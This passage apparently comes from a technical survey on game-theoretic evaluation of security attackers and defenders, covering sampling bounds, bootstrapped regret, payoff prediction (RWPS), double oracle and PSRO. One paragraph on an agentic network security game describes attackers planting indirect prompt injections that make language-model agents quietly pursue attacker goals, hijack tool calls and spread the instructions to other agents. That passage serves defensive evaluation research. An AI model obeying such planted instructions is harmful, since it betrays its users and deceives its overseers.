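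Their experiments used four random zero-sum games with 80 strategies per side and the same maximum possible noise. Pruning sharply reduced the number of runs when most payoffs were much less noisy than that maximum, but made little difference when most were close to it.

The algorithm from Areyan Viqueira and colleagues instead stops sampling a strategy once the data show, with high probability, that it cannot be part of an equilibrium. For mixed equilibria, it drops a strategy when another one earns clearly more against everything the opponent might play. For example, an attacker that does worse than another attacker against all 21 defenders can be dropped even if its exact success rates are still uncertain. The result is no longer a uniform approximation, because the estimates for the dropped cells remain inaccurate, but the guarantee about equilibria still holds.

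They compared this algorithm with a single fixed sample size on random zero-sum games with payoffs between −10 and 10. The table gives the total number of payoff samples, in millions, for a target error of 0.125.

| Strategies per side | Fixed sample, Hoeffding | Pruning, Hoeffding | Pruning, estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 2.68 | 2.42 |
| 20 | 11.71 | 8.29 | 7.08 |
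| 30 | 28.41 | 16.91 | 13.83 |

With five strategies per side, the pruning algorithm used more samples than the fixed design because there were few strategies to drop. The better version of the algorithm used about half as many samples as the fixed design when each side had 30 strategies. The comparison slightly understates how well pruning performed, since its final errors were below 0.1 in all of these games.

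Pruning also fails when many strategies are about equally good. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues saw no gain from it in Grab the Dollar, a game in which two players choose when to seize a prize. Once one player has grabbed first, the exact timing doesn't matter, so many strategies have identical payoffs and few are clearly worse than others. A security table with twenty slightly different versions of one trained attacker could have the same problem. At the small budgets that Lanier and colleagues used, progressive sampling couldn't prune any profiles.

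### Bootstrapped regret

Many evaluators can do perhaps a hundred runs per pair. For the 21-by-21 table, Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees only that the estimated payoffs are within 0.22 of the true ones and that an equilibrium of the estimated table has a regret of at most 0.44, which is nearly useless when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The actual regret is usually much lower. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues measured it in ten classes of random games and found that equilibria of the estimated tables were consistently more accurate than the theory guaranteed.

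An evaluator can estimate the regret of a particular equilibrium with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that uses the spread of the data to judge how much an estimate might vary. Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman, in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, adapted it to game tables. The evaluator keeps the result of every run and proceeds as follows:

1. For each cell with *m* results, draw *m* results at random from that same cell, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
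2. Average the drawn results to make a new table.
3. Calculate the regret of the original equilibrium in the new table, without solving for a new equilibrium.
4. Repeat many times and record the distribution of regrets.

The 95th percentile of this distribution is an upper estimate of the true regret. If a run produces payoffs for both players, the evaluator should draw both payoffs together, because they may be related.

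Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with an auction small enough to solve exactly. Two bidders compete for two goods, and each bids either 0.3 or 0.7 of what an item is worth to it. The researchers sampled each profile 20 times. Because payoffs can vary over a range of 28, even Bennett's inequality with the true variance guarantees that the estimated payoffs are accurate only to within about 5.63. By the 2τ theorem, the regret of an estimated equilibrium is then at most about 11.3, a bound far too loose to be informative at this game's payoff scale.

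The estimated table has one symmetric equilibrium, in which each bidder uses 0.3 with probability 0.35. Over 50 resampled tables, its regret had a mean of 0.24, a median of 0.16 and a 95th percentile of 0.72. Its true regret was 0.01, which Wellman and colleagues call lucky but not extraordinarily so.

The bootstrap gives smaller numbers because its assurance is weaker. Bennett's limit holds with a proven probability and covers every equilibrium of the table. The 0.72 applies only to the one profile tested, and it is reliable only if the 20 results observed in each cell are representative of all the results the simulator could produce. Wiedenbeck and colleagues knew of no theory that could prove the 95th percentile is above the true regret 95% of the time, so they tested this on simulated data.

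They created 1,000 random games for each of several settings, added noise, solved the estimated tables and compared the bootstrapped regrets with the true ones. They also used data from a credit network simulator. In their tabulated results, the true regret was below the 95th percentile of the bootstrapped regrets in 92% to 99.7% of cases. The estimates became much tighter with more data. In one noisy setting with payoffs from 0 to 100, the 95th percentile for pure equilibria fell from 34.4 with ten samples per profile to 1.5 with a hundred.

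The method was less reliable with very few samples and when the evaluator used the bootstrapped regret to decide when to stop. Wiedenbeck and colleagues tried sampling until the 95th percentile of the bootstrapped regret for some equilibrium fell to 0.5. In their noisiest random games, this rule stopped after an average of 94 samples per profile, while a common alternative, which waits until every average payoff has a small standard error, ran to the cap of 1,000. But the equilibria accepted by the quicker rule had a mean true regret of 0.93, almost twice the intended threshold, and true regret was no higher than the 95th percentile for only 90% of them. The researchers recommend extra samples when payoffs are very noisy. Testing the chosen equilibrium on new runs would also remove the advantage it got from lucky results in the first set.

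The bootstrap can fail on security data because breaches can be rare. If an attacker never gets past a defender in 20 runs, every resample of those runs also has zero breaches, so the bootstrap gives a breach rate of zero with no margin of error. But a defender with a true breach rate of 10% would have no breaches in 20 runs about 12% of the time. In such cases, the evaluator needs either more runs or a bound such as Hoeffding's, which leaves a margin of error even when every result is the same.

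## Choosing which attacker-defender pairs to simulate

Most of the sample sizes in the previous section apply when the evaluator simulates every pair. If the simulator is slow, the evaluator can save a lot of time by skipping pairs that don't affect the equilibrium.

### The entries that decide an equilibrium

To check whether a profile is an equilibrium, an evaluator needs only its entry and the entries for profiles in which one player has switched strategies. If the company always runs D1 and the attacker always uses A1, the attacker's alternatives are in D1's row and the company's are in A1's column. In the previous section's 21-by-21 table, that row and column contain 41 of the 441 entries.

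Computing regret for mixed strategies takes more entries. Suppose the company mixes two of its 21 defenders and the attacker mixes two of its 21 programs. The attacker's regret depends on how all 21 programs do against the company's two defenders, which takes 42 entries. The company's regret depends on how all 21 defenders do against the attacker's two programs, which takes another 42. Four entries appear in both sets, so the total is 80. The other 361 entries pair a defender the company never runs with a program the attacker never uses, so neither side can reach them by changing only its own strategy.

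Lanier and colleagues give the general count. With *n*_D defenders and *n*_A attackers, of which the equilibrium uses *s*_D and *s*_A, it is

B* = *n*_D *s*_A + *n*_A *s*_D − *s*_D *s*_A.

If each side mixes 12 of its 21 strategies, B* is 252 + 252 − 144 = 360, or 82% of the table. Skipping pairs therefore saves fewer simulations when the equilibrium uses more strategies.

### How many entries a search needs

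Checking a candidate equilibrium takes few simulations, but the evaluator has to find one first. In *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2013) studied how many payoff entries an algorithm must look up in the worst case if each lookup returns exact payoffs. Finding an exact equilibrium may require looking up every entry, even in a zero-sum game. Their proof uses a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random. After tiny changes to the payoffs, the game still has a single equilibrium that uses every strategy, but its exact probabilities now depend on every entry.

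A rough equilibrium takes far fewer lookups. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each side has |S| strategies, this procedure finds a 0.5-Nash equilibrium with 2|S| − 1 lookups:

1. Pick any defender.
2. Look up its results against all |S| attackers and find the attacker's best response.
3. Look up that attacker's results against the other |S| − 1 defenders and find the company's best response.
4. Have the attacker always use the program from step 2, and have the company run the defenders from steps 1 and 3 with probability one half each.

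The attacker plays a best response whenever the company runs the first defender, and the company plays one whenever it runs the second. Each side therefore falls short of a best response at most half the time, and by at most 1, so its regret is at most 0.5.

In the breach table, starting from D1 leads to A2 and then to D2, after three of the four possible lookups. The company runs D1 and D2 equally often against A2, which gives a breach rate of 45%. The attacker can't raise that rate, but the company could cut it to 20% by always running D2, so exploitability is 0.25.

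Regret of half the payoff range is a poor guarantee, but improving on it takes many lookups. Fearnley and Savani (2013), in *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries*, proved that a deterministic algorithm needs a number of lookups proportional to |S|² to guarantee any fixed level of regret below 0.5. In their construction, the first few lookups for every attacker show wins, but only one attacker wins against every defender. An algorithm that has made few lookups per attacker can't identify that one, so it may give it almost no weight. The attacking side could then win every contest by switching to that attacker, while the company could win nearly every contest against the proposed mixture by randomising uniformly. The two regrets add up to nearly 1, so at least one of them is close to 0.5 or higher.

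Choosing lookups at random avoids this barrier. According to Fearnley and Savani, a randomised algorithm by Goldberg and Roth finds an ε-Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game with on the order of |S| log |S| / ε² lookups. In general-sum games, a similar number of lookups is enough to reach a regret of about 0.38. These results help only with very large tables. Ignoring the constant factor, 21 strategies per side and an ε of 0.05 would require about 25,600 lookups, while the full table has only 441 entries. At this ε, the number of lookups falls below the table's size, |S|², at roughly 3,200 strategies per side.

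### Minimum-regret-first search

Real games are usually easier than the worst case, and evaluators have long relied on search heuristics that have no worst-case guarantee. *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) proposed minimum-regret-first search. For each profile it has simulated, the algorithm records the largest gain found so far from one player switching strategy. Untested switches can only raise that figure, so it is a lower bound on the profile's regret. The algorithm repeatedly takes the profile with the lowest bound and simulates one of its untested switches, preferring the kind that has most often produced a gain. Once it has tested every switch from a profile, the bound equals that profile's regret.

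In five-player games with ten strategies each and independent random payoffs, the search explored 37% of the 100,000 profiles on average before it confirmed a pure equilibrium. These games are a hard test because knowing one payoff doesn't help predict another. In congestion games, where players choose among shared facilities and their payoffs depend on how many others choose the same ones, the search needed 0.15% of 65,536 profiles.

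These experiments considered only pure profiles, and many security games have no pure equilibrium. In the breach table, the search would end at D2 against A2, which has a regret of 0.4. Wellman and colleagues describe an extension to mixed strategies. The evaluator finds an equilibrium of a block of the table in which every payoff is known, then simulates switches from it to strategies outside the block. If a switch raises the payoff of the player who makes it, the evaluator adds that strategy to the block and simulates the missing pairs. If no switch does, the block's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full table. In the worst case, the block grows to include the full table.

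Minimum-regret-first search also handles noise poorly because it uses the same number of runs on every profile it visits, even those that look unpromising after a few. For noisy games, Jordan and colleagues proposed information-gain search, which samples the profile expected to most improve the estimate of which profile has the lowest regret.

### Predicting payoffs

Both searches leave unsimulated entries blank, but the evaluator can predict them from the entries already in the table. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with their three-bidder auction. To estimate what a bidder earns by offering 0.4 of an item's value when the other two offer 0.3, they average its payoffs from offering 0.3 and 0.5. The prediction is 47.85 and the simulated value is 50.48.

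Trained policies don't lie along a line like this, so a model has to learn how they relate. *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games* (Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck, 2019) trains a model to predict a player's payoff from switching to each strategy when the others play a given mixture. It then runs more simulations near each candidate equilibrium and retrains the model. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) applies the idea to families of related games, using a fixed number of simulator queries per family.

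### Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling

In September 2026, Lanier and colleagues introduced Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS), which combines a learned payoff model with a rule for choosing pairs. It is designed for evaluations that add a new attacker and defender in every round. Each round, RWPS simulates a few pairs, predicts the payoffs for the rest and solves the completed payoff table. It keeps every simulated payoff, so the model has more data each round.

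The model needs a description of each strategy that doesn't require a simulation. For a neural network policy, this can be the average and spread of its outputs in 32 test situations. Without such a description, a label will do, but the model can then learn only that some strategies tend to do better than others. RWPS trains three small neural networks, each on a different random resample of the known entries, to predict both players' payoffs from the two strategies' descriptions. The average of the networks' outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement, σ̂, measures its uncertainty. With fewer than eight known entries, RWPS instead uses a simpler model that combines one number per row with one per column.

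RWPS then scores each unsimulated pair of defender *i* and attacker *j*:

score = *p*ᵢ × *q*ⱼ × σ̂ᵢⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ are the two strategies' estimated equilibrium weights. A pair with weights of 0.4 and 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.05 scores 0.01. A pair with weights of 0.02 and 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.3 scores 0.0003, so RWPS simulates the first pair even though its uncertainty is much lower.

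The evaluator is still trying to find the equilibrium, so the weights have to be estimates. RWPS solves 32 random versions of the table, each of which leaves out a fifth of the strategies and varies the predicted payoffs according to their uncertainty. It then averages each player's mixtures over these solutions and moves the averages a quarter of the way towards equal weights, so that no strategy's weight falls to zero.

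The order of these operations affects which pairs get a positive score. Suppose D1 plays A1 in half the versions and D2 plays A2 in the other half. Averaging first gives all four strategies some weight, so D1 against A2 also gets a positive score. If RWPS multiplied the weights within each version and then averaged, that pair would score zero, even though its payoff may determine which version is right.

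RWPS ignores the score for 15% of its choices and picks a pair at random. An attacker might act just like a known weak one in all 32 test situations but have an exploit that works in some other situation. The model would predict that this attacker is weak, and the estimated equilibrium would give it little probability. Lanier and colleagues proved that any deterministic rule based only on descriptions and past results can miss such an attacker, because the rule would make the same choices whether or not the exploit existed. Random picks eventually reach every pair, but in a round of ten picks only one or two are random, so a hidden exploit could easily go undetected in a short evaluation.

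### Which payoff errors matter

RWPS leaves some predictions badly wrong if the equilibrium doesn't use them. The 2τ theorem is then of little use because τ is the largest error anywhere in the table. Lanier and colleagues derived a tighter bound that accounts for where the errors are.

With u, û and the estimated equilibrium (*x*, *y*) as in the 2τ proof, let e = û − u be the error in the first player's payoff. The error against a mixture is an average over the opponent's strategies, so e(*s*, *y*) = Σ *y*(*a*) e(*s*, *a*), where *y*(*a*) is the probability that the opponent uses *a*. For any alternative *s*,

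u(*s*, *y*) = û(*s*, *y*) − e(*s*, *y*) ≤ û(*x*, *y*) − e(*s*, *y*) = u(*x*, *y*) + e(*x*, *y*) − e(*s*, *y*).

The middle step holds because *x* is a best response in the estimated table. The first player's regret is therefore at most the largest value of e(*x*, *y*) − e(*s*, *y*) over strategies *s*. Errors raise this bound only if they overestimate what the player's own mixture earns or underestimate what an alternative earns. If the signs of the errors are unknown, regret is at most twice the largest value of Σ *y*(*a*) |e(*s*, *a*)|. An error of 0.5 against an opponent strategy weighted 10% adds at most 0.05 to that sum, and an error against an unused strategy adds nothing.

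In the earlier breach table, the evaluator estimated D1's breach rate against A2 as 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the estimated equilibrium gave A2 a weight of 0.625. The estimate therefore understates D1's average breach rate against the equilibrium attacker by 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.125. The company runs D1 half the time and makes no error about D2, so it underestimates its own mixture's breach rate by 0.0625. The signed bound on its regret is 0.0625, which equals its true regret. The unsigned bound is 0.25, and the bound from the 2τ theorem is 0.4.

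Over 240 test runs, the signed bound averaged a quarter of the 2τ bound. It held in every run, allowing for small errors in solving the table. But computing the signed bound requires the true payoffs, which an evaluator doesn't have.

If the evaluator simulates all B* entries for the equilibrium it reports, prediction errors can't affect either player's regret, and only sampling noise remains. The evaluator doesn't know at the start which entries those are, but it can solve the table, simulate the missing entries, and repeat until none are missing. This takes at most *n*_D + *n*_A rounds and never requires simulating more than the full table. RWPS's score isn't designed to achieve this coverage, so an evaluator who wants the guarantee has to add these rounds.

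Lanier and colleagues also give a certificate, an upper limit on exploitability that can be computed without the true payoffs. To compute it, the evaluator must simulate every pair that the equilibrium uses, assume that any unsimulated alternative earns the highest possible payoff, calculate how much each player could gain by switching, and add a margin for noise. Lanier and colleagues write in their conclusion that their tighter bounds need no access to the true payoffs, but that is true only of the certificate, which is much looser. With four runs per pair, the certificate averaged 0.94 in two test games and 0.52 in a third, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average exploitability in those games was between 0.017 and 0.062.

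Tightening the guarantee to an exploitability of at most about 0.10 takes 101 runs for each of the 80 pairs, or 8,080 in total. The similar guarantee in the previous section took 863,000 runs, mostly because it assumed noisier runs. The test games have a standard deviation of 0.1 per run, whereas a contest that ends in a breach half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5. At that noise level, the same formula requires about 2,600 runs per pair, or 208,000 in total, which is roughly a quarter of the previous section's figure.

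### Tests with growing pools

The main experiment used two artificial general-sum games with 21 strategies per side. In the first, each strategy has a hidden quality, and payoffs depend mainly on the product of the two chosen strategies' qualities. The descriptions given to the model reveal each strategy's quality. The second is Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides five soldiers among three battlefields that the players value differently.

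Each side's pool grew from three to fourteen strategies over twelve rounds. In each round, a method could simulate only 5% of the attacker-defender pairs in the table, running each four times. Lanier and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 random seeds and measured final exploitability against all 21 strategies.

| Method | Hidden quality | Colonel Blotto | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
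| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Information-gain search | 0.113 | 0.276 | 256 |
| Random pairs, no learned model | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Every pair | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

RWPS did significantly better than minimum-regret-first search in both games. In the hidden-quality game, RWPS used a third as many runs as simulating every pair, and its average was slightly lower, but not statistically significantly so. In Blotto, simulating every pair was clearly better than RWPS. B* predicts this pattern because the equilibrium uses two strategies per side in the hidden-quality game and twelve in Blotto.

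The learned model accounted for 62% of RWPS's improvement over random pairs with no model, and the score accounted for the other 38%. When the researchers kept the model but picked pairs at random, exploitability was 0.058 in the first game and 0.162 in Blotto, lower than with minimum-regret-first search and no model.

The hidden-quality game is unusually well suited to this kind of prediction because each payoff is exactly the product of a row number and a column number. The descriptions also helped. When the researchers replaced them with random numbers in a separate five-seed test, RWPS finished at 0.060, compared with 0.053 for minimum-regret-first search.

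### Tests on security simulators

Lanier and colleagues also used CyGym, a simulated network in which an attacker takes over machines and a defender tries to stop it. Each side had six strategies. Every method started with the payoffs for a five-by-five block, leaving 11 entries to simulate. RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one entry, while minimum-regret-first search and random sampling without the model needed most of the 11. Choosing entries at random but still using the model did almost as well as the full method, so here too most of the benefit came from the model's predictions.

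For their other security test, the researchers built the Agentic Network Security Game, which replaces CyGym's machines with language-model agents that pass work to one another. The attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads. With indirect prompt injection, the agent completes its legitimate task and also pursues the attacker's goal, so the attack is hard to notice. The attacker can instead hijack one of the agent's tool calls, which does more damage but is easier to detect because the legitimate output never arrives. A subverted agent can pass the instructions on to other agents through its own output.

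In this general-sum game, the defender can audit an agent, give it a new prompt, reset it or cut it off from the network. Audits are unreliable, though more valuable attacker goals are easier to detect. Resets restore normal behaviour but erase the agent's context. The attacker can't see resets, so it has to probe agents to find out which ones it still controls.

With seven strategies per side and 13 entries to simulate, RWPS again reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one entry, compared with four without the score. The researchers had to use the simple row-and-column model throughout this test because the neural networks predicted the missing payoffs less accurately than a plain average did. An evaluator without the missing payoffs could not have discovered this. The game describes each agent mainly by whether it is benign or malicious and by the age of its context, so the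 test evaluates how well equilibria are computed, not how easily any particular language model is subverted.

On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, the differences between payoffs were smaller than the noise, and every method that simulated any attacker-defender pairs did about equally well.

Skipping pairs saved little in tables this small, since simulating 11 or 13 more would have completed them. Exploitability is also measured only against the six or seven strategies in each pool, so it would not reveal an outside attacker like A3.

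RWPS also depends on results from earlier rounds. In the first round of the hidden-quality game, its exploitability was 0.262, compared with 0.180 for minimum-regret-first search, and it did better than that method only as results accumulated. An evaluator comparing a fixed list of products has no earlier rounds to learn from, and Lanier and colleagues report that minimum-regret-first search works better in that situation when the budget is small.

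## Training new attackers and defenders against the current equilibrium

Every method so far uses only strategies the evaluator already has. To find an attacker like A3, which is in the true game but missing from the table, the evaluator has to search for strategies that beat the current equilibrium. The usual way to organise that search comes from research on robot navigation.

### Double oracle

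*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double oracle algorithm to plan a robot's route across a mapped building where an opponent has placed hidden sensors. The robot's strategies are paths, and the opponent's are sensor placements. Two sensors and 100 possible locations give 4,950 placements, and there are far too many paths to list. But if the probability of each placement is known, a standard shortest-path method can find the path with the lowest average penalty for distance and exposure to sensors.

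Researchers call a procedure that returns a best response an oracle. The algorithm uses one for each side:

1. Start with one arbitrary strategy per side.
2. Solve the game restricted to the strategies collected so far.
3. For each side, search all its strategies for a best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture.
4. Add both responses and go back to step 2. Stop when neither response is new.

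When the algorithm stops, the restricted game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game, because each side has searched all its strategies and found none better than what it already had. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm has to add every strategy before it stops.

The robot problem was far from the worst case. In one solution, the opponent put 99% of its probability on four of the 32 possible sensor placements. On a map of 54 by 45 cells, double oracle took 1.9 seconds, while solving the whole game took 56.8 seconds. On a larger map with 92 placements, double oracle took 18 seconds and solving the whole game took almost two and a half hours, though McMahan and colleagues attribute part of that difference to their computer running low on memory.

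### Extending the breach table

In the first section's equilibrium, the company runs D1 with probability 0.4 and D2 with probability 0.6, and 40% of contests end in a breach. The A3 in that section always recognised the defender. Suppose a search finds a less reliable version that always recognises D2 but recognises D1 only two-thirds of the time. It breaches D1 50% of the time and D2 60% of the time. Against the company's mixture, it succeeds in 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 56% of contests. This is more than the equilibrium's 40%, so the evaluator adds it to the table.

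If the company runs D1 with probability *p*, the breach rates are now:

- against A1, 0.6 − 0.5*p*
- against A2, 0.2 + 0.5*p*
- against A3, 0.6 − 0.1*p*

A3 does at least as well as A1 at every *p*, so the attacker no longer needs A1. The company does best at *p* = 2/3, where the lines for A2 and A3 cross and the breach rate is 53.3%. In equilibrium, the attacker plays A2 with probability 1/6 and A3 with probability 5/6.

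The company now trains a defender against that attacker mixture and gets D3. A1 and A2 each breach it 30% of the time, and A3 breaches it 40% of the time.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **D2** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **D3** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A3 and D3 are each the best choice against the other, so the new equilibrium is A3 against D3 without any randomising, and the breach rate is back to 40%. D1 and D2 stay in the table because a later attacker could make them useful again.

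For clarity, this example added strategies for one side at a time, but double oracle would train both sides against the original equilibrium. A3 breaches the old defender mixture 56% of the time, and the old attacker mixture breaches D3 30% of the time, so both would enter in the first round.

If A3 and D3 are true best responses, those two figures also bound the equilibrium breach rate of the true game. The company can hold every attacker to at most 56% by keeping its old mixture, and the attacker can get at least 30% by keeping its own. The 26-point gap is the sum of the two sides' regrets, 16 for the attacker and 10 for the company. McMahan and colleagues suggest stopping once this gap is small enough.

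### Policy-space response oracles

Shortest-path methods cannot find the best attack on a simulated network. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore replaced the exact oracle with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), also estimates payoffs by simulation and lets the evaluator choose which opponents a new policy trains against.

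```
collect at least one defender and one attacker
simulate every pair and record the average payoffs
repeat until the budget runs out or neither side improves:
    choose a training target: a mixture of the defenders
        and a mixture of the attackers in the table
    for each side:
        create a new policy
        for many episodes:
            draw one opponent from the other side's mixture
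            play the episode and update the new policy
    add both new policies to the table
    simulate the missing pairs
solve the final table
```

The opponents don't learn while the new policy trains, so the learner faces a fixed environment and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will work. The learner doesn't observe which opponent it has drawn, so it can benefit from finding out during the episode. For example, an attacker trained against 40% D1 and 60% D2 can learn to probe first, as A3 does.

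Researchers used automated search in empirical game-theoretic analysis before deep neural networks made the approach practical in much larger games. Wellman and colleagues describe a 2006 study that used a genetic algorithm to find a trading strategy that did well against a table's equilibrium, and *Policy Space Response Oracles* describes a 2009 study that used an early form of reinforcement learning. According to the same survey, algorithms inspired by PSRO have beaten human experts at the video game StarCraft.

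### Choosing the training target

The meta-strategy solver is the rule that picks the training target. The simplest one returns the table's Nash equilibrium, which makes PSRO a version of double oracle with approximate responses. Another gives every policy in the table equal weight, which reproduces fictitious play, a method from 1951. A third picks only the opponent's latest policy, an approach usually called self-play. In the original breach table, self-play would cycle through the same four programs forever.

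A Nash target can produce a poor response because the learner never meets opponents outside the equilibrium. Go back to the point where the table has D1 and D2 against A1, A2 and A3. The attacker's equilibrium mixture doesn't include A1. Suppose the company could train either D3 or another defender, D4, which A1, A2 and A3 breach 90%, 30% and 35% of the time. Each training target ranks the two by their average breach rate against a different attacker mixture:

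| Training target | D3 | D4 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.383 | 0.342 | D4 |
| Latest attacker only | 0.400 | 0.350 | D4 |
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.517 | D3 |
| 70% Nash, 30% equal weights | 0.368 | 0.394 | D3 |

The Nash target favours D4, even though A1 nearly always gets past it. When the evaluator simulates D4 against A1 and solves the table again, the equilibrium breach rate falls only to 46.8%, whereas adding D3 would have lowered it to 40%. Later rounds could still find D3, but training is expensive and a real evaluation may have only a few rounds.

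Equal weights avoid this problem, but the learner then trains much of the time against obsolete opponents. With a hundred attackers in the table, a new one that exploits a serious weakness gets only 1% of the training episodes. As a compromise, researchers have mixed the two targets in simulated patrols against poachers.

Lanctot and colleagues proposed another compromise, projected replicator dynamics. Replicator dynamics is a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that do better than average become more common. If *x*ₖ is the probability of policy *k*, it changes at the rate

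d*x*ₖ/d*t* = *x*ₖ × (payoff of policy *k* − average payoff of the mixture).

The algorithm takes small steps in this direction and corrects the probabilities after each step so that none falls below γ divided by the number of policies. With γ = 0.3 and three attackers, A1 would keep a probability of at least 0.1, which is enough to make D3 the better response no matter how the remaining probability is divided among the attackers.

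In Leduc poker, a faster version of PSRO that trains several generations of policies in parallel reached its lowest total regret with γ = 0.4. Both PSRO and this parallel version improved faster at first than a neural-network form of fictitious play, but fictitious play eventually reached lower regret. The PSRO policies won more against weak fixed opponents.

Their clearest evidence of overfitting came from laser tag. Two agents learned at the same time and scored by hitting each other with light beams. On a small map, pairs that had trained together had an average combined score of 30.4. Pairs drawn from separate but otherwise identical training runs averaged 20.0, a drop of 34%. On the largest map, the drop was 72%. With the parallel version of PSRO, the drops were 5.5% and 15%, so training against a mixture made the agents much less dependent on a familiar opponent.

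General-sum games can have several equilibria, which adds another form of overfitting. A learner that trains against one equilibrium may never find the strategies that matter in the others.

Rectified Nash instead trains each policy only against the equilibrium opponents that it beats or ties with. This builds on the policy's strengths and tends to produce specialists. But the method was designed for symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players choose from the same strategies, so it doesn't directly apply to attackers and defenders.

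### When adding strategies raises regret

Adding strategies to a table can make its equilibrium worse, as Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman showed with a four-strategy game in *Strategy Exploration in Empirical Games* (2010). Both players have the same options, and each number is the row player's payoff.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **X** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Y** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
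| **Z** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the evaluator discovers the strategies in alphabetical order. At each stage, the table's only equilibrium is for both players to use the newest strategy. A player's regret in the true game is what it could gain by switching to Z, which is 4 − 1 = 3 when both use W, 6 − 2 = 4 when both use X, and 8 − 3 = 5 when both use Y. Regret falls to 0 only when Z enters the table.

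A perfect oracle would find Z immediately, because Z is the best response to W. The sequence occurs only if the oracle is weak and returns a small improvement each time. But *Policy Space Response Oracles* cites another game in which regret rises until the last round even with exact best responses.

An evaluator who stopped after finding Y would do better to report W, which has a regret of 3. W is the minimum-regret profile of that table, which is the profile with the lowest regret in the true game among those that use only collected strategies. The minimum regret can't rise as the table grows, because every earlier profile is still available. In this game it goes 3, 3, 3, 0.

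New attackers and defenders can also be trained against the minimum-regret profile. Suppose the table contains only D1, D2, A1 and A2, but A3 also exists in the true game. At the table's equilibrium, the company's worst-case breach rate is 56%. Running D1 two-thirds of the time and D2 the rest would lower it to 53.3%. The evaluator can't find this mixture from the table alone because A3 isn't in it. Finding it requires searching for new attackers while adjusting the defender's probabilities, which is practical in some two-player zero-sum games but takes a great deal of computation in general.

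### Comparing training targets fairly

Researchers usually compare training targets by running PSRO with each one and plotting how fast regret falls. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* found that many such comparisons were misleading because they used a different solution rule for each method. For example, a study might measure regret at the Nash equilibrium for policies trained against a Nash equilibrium, but at an equal-weight mixture for policies trained against an equal-weight mixture.

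The paper uses a symmetric zero-sum game to demonstrate the problem. Strategy *b* beats *a* by 0.1, *c* beats *a* by 3, and *b* beats *c* by 2. Both methods start with *a* and add *c*. The Nash-trained method then adds *b*, which completes the game. The equal-weights method finds *c* again in the third round and adds *b* only in the fourth. The table shows regret per player in the full game.

| Round | Nash-trained, solved for Nash | Equal-weights-trained, solved with equal weights | Equal-weights-trained, solved for Nash |
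|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.37 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.03 | 0 |

In round 2, the equal-weights method appears to be ahead, although both methods have collected exactly the same strategies. It appears to improve in round 3 without adding any. The last column uses the same solution rule as the first and shows the real difference, which is that the equal-weights method found *b* one round later. (In round 3, its weights are one-third on *a* and two-thirds on *c*, since it found *c* twice.)

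A fair comparison therefore applies the same solution rule to every table. The minimum-regret profile is the best choice in principle because it measures how good the collected strategies could be. If finding it takes too much computation, the researchers recommend whichever available rule gives the lowest regret across all the runs.

The choice of rule made a large difference in Leduc poker. Projected replicator dynamics appeared far better than Nash when each method used its own rule, but there was little difference when both were solved for Nash. With the recommended rule, projected replicator dynamics had a small but consistent advantage in later rounds.

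Security evaluators also can't compute exact regret. A common substitute is to pool the strategies from all runs and measure regret only against that pool. This reversed the ranking in one of the paper's poker tests, where fictitious play had higher regret than its competitor in the true game but lower regret against the pool. An evaluator could make the same kind of error by testing a defender only against attackers trained to beat earlier defenders.

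### Rewarding diversity

An evaluator can also change what the new policy tries to maximise. The usual modification adds a bonus for being different:

training score = payoff against the target + λ × diversity

The weight λ sets how much payoff the learner should give up for novelty. One measure of diversity compares two policies' behaviour, for example which situations they reach and what they do there. Another compares their results against known opponents. If D1 is already in the table, a new defender with the same breach rates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5 against A1, A2 and A3 adds no diversity of results, even if it issues completely different commands.

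Several measures based on results reward policies that enlarge the gamescape, the range of results that mixtures of the collected policies can produce. These measures can favor strategies that are different but useless. For example, an attacker that never breaches D1 or D2 has results of (0, 0), which no mixture of A1, A2 and A3 can match, so adding it enlarges the gamescape without helping the attacking side.

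*Policy Space Response Oracles* describes a 2023 method that enlarges the policy hull, the range of behaviour that mixtures of the collected policies can produce. Its inventors showed that a larger hull means lower regret for the best available mixture. The method is therefore a more direct way to approach equilibrium, but it requires a way to measure distances between policies.

### Language models that write the policies

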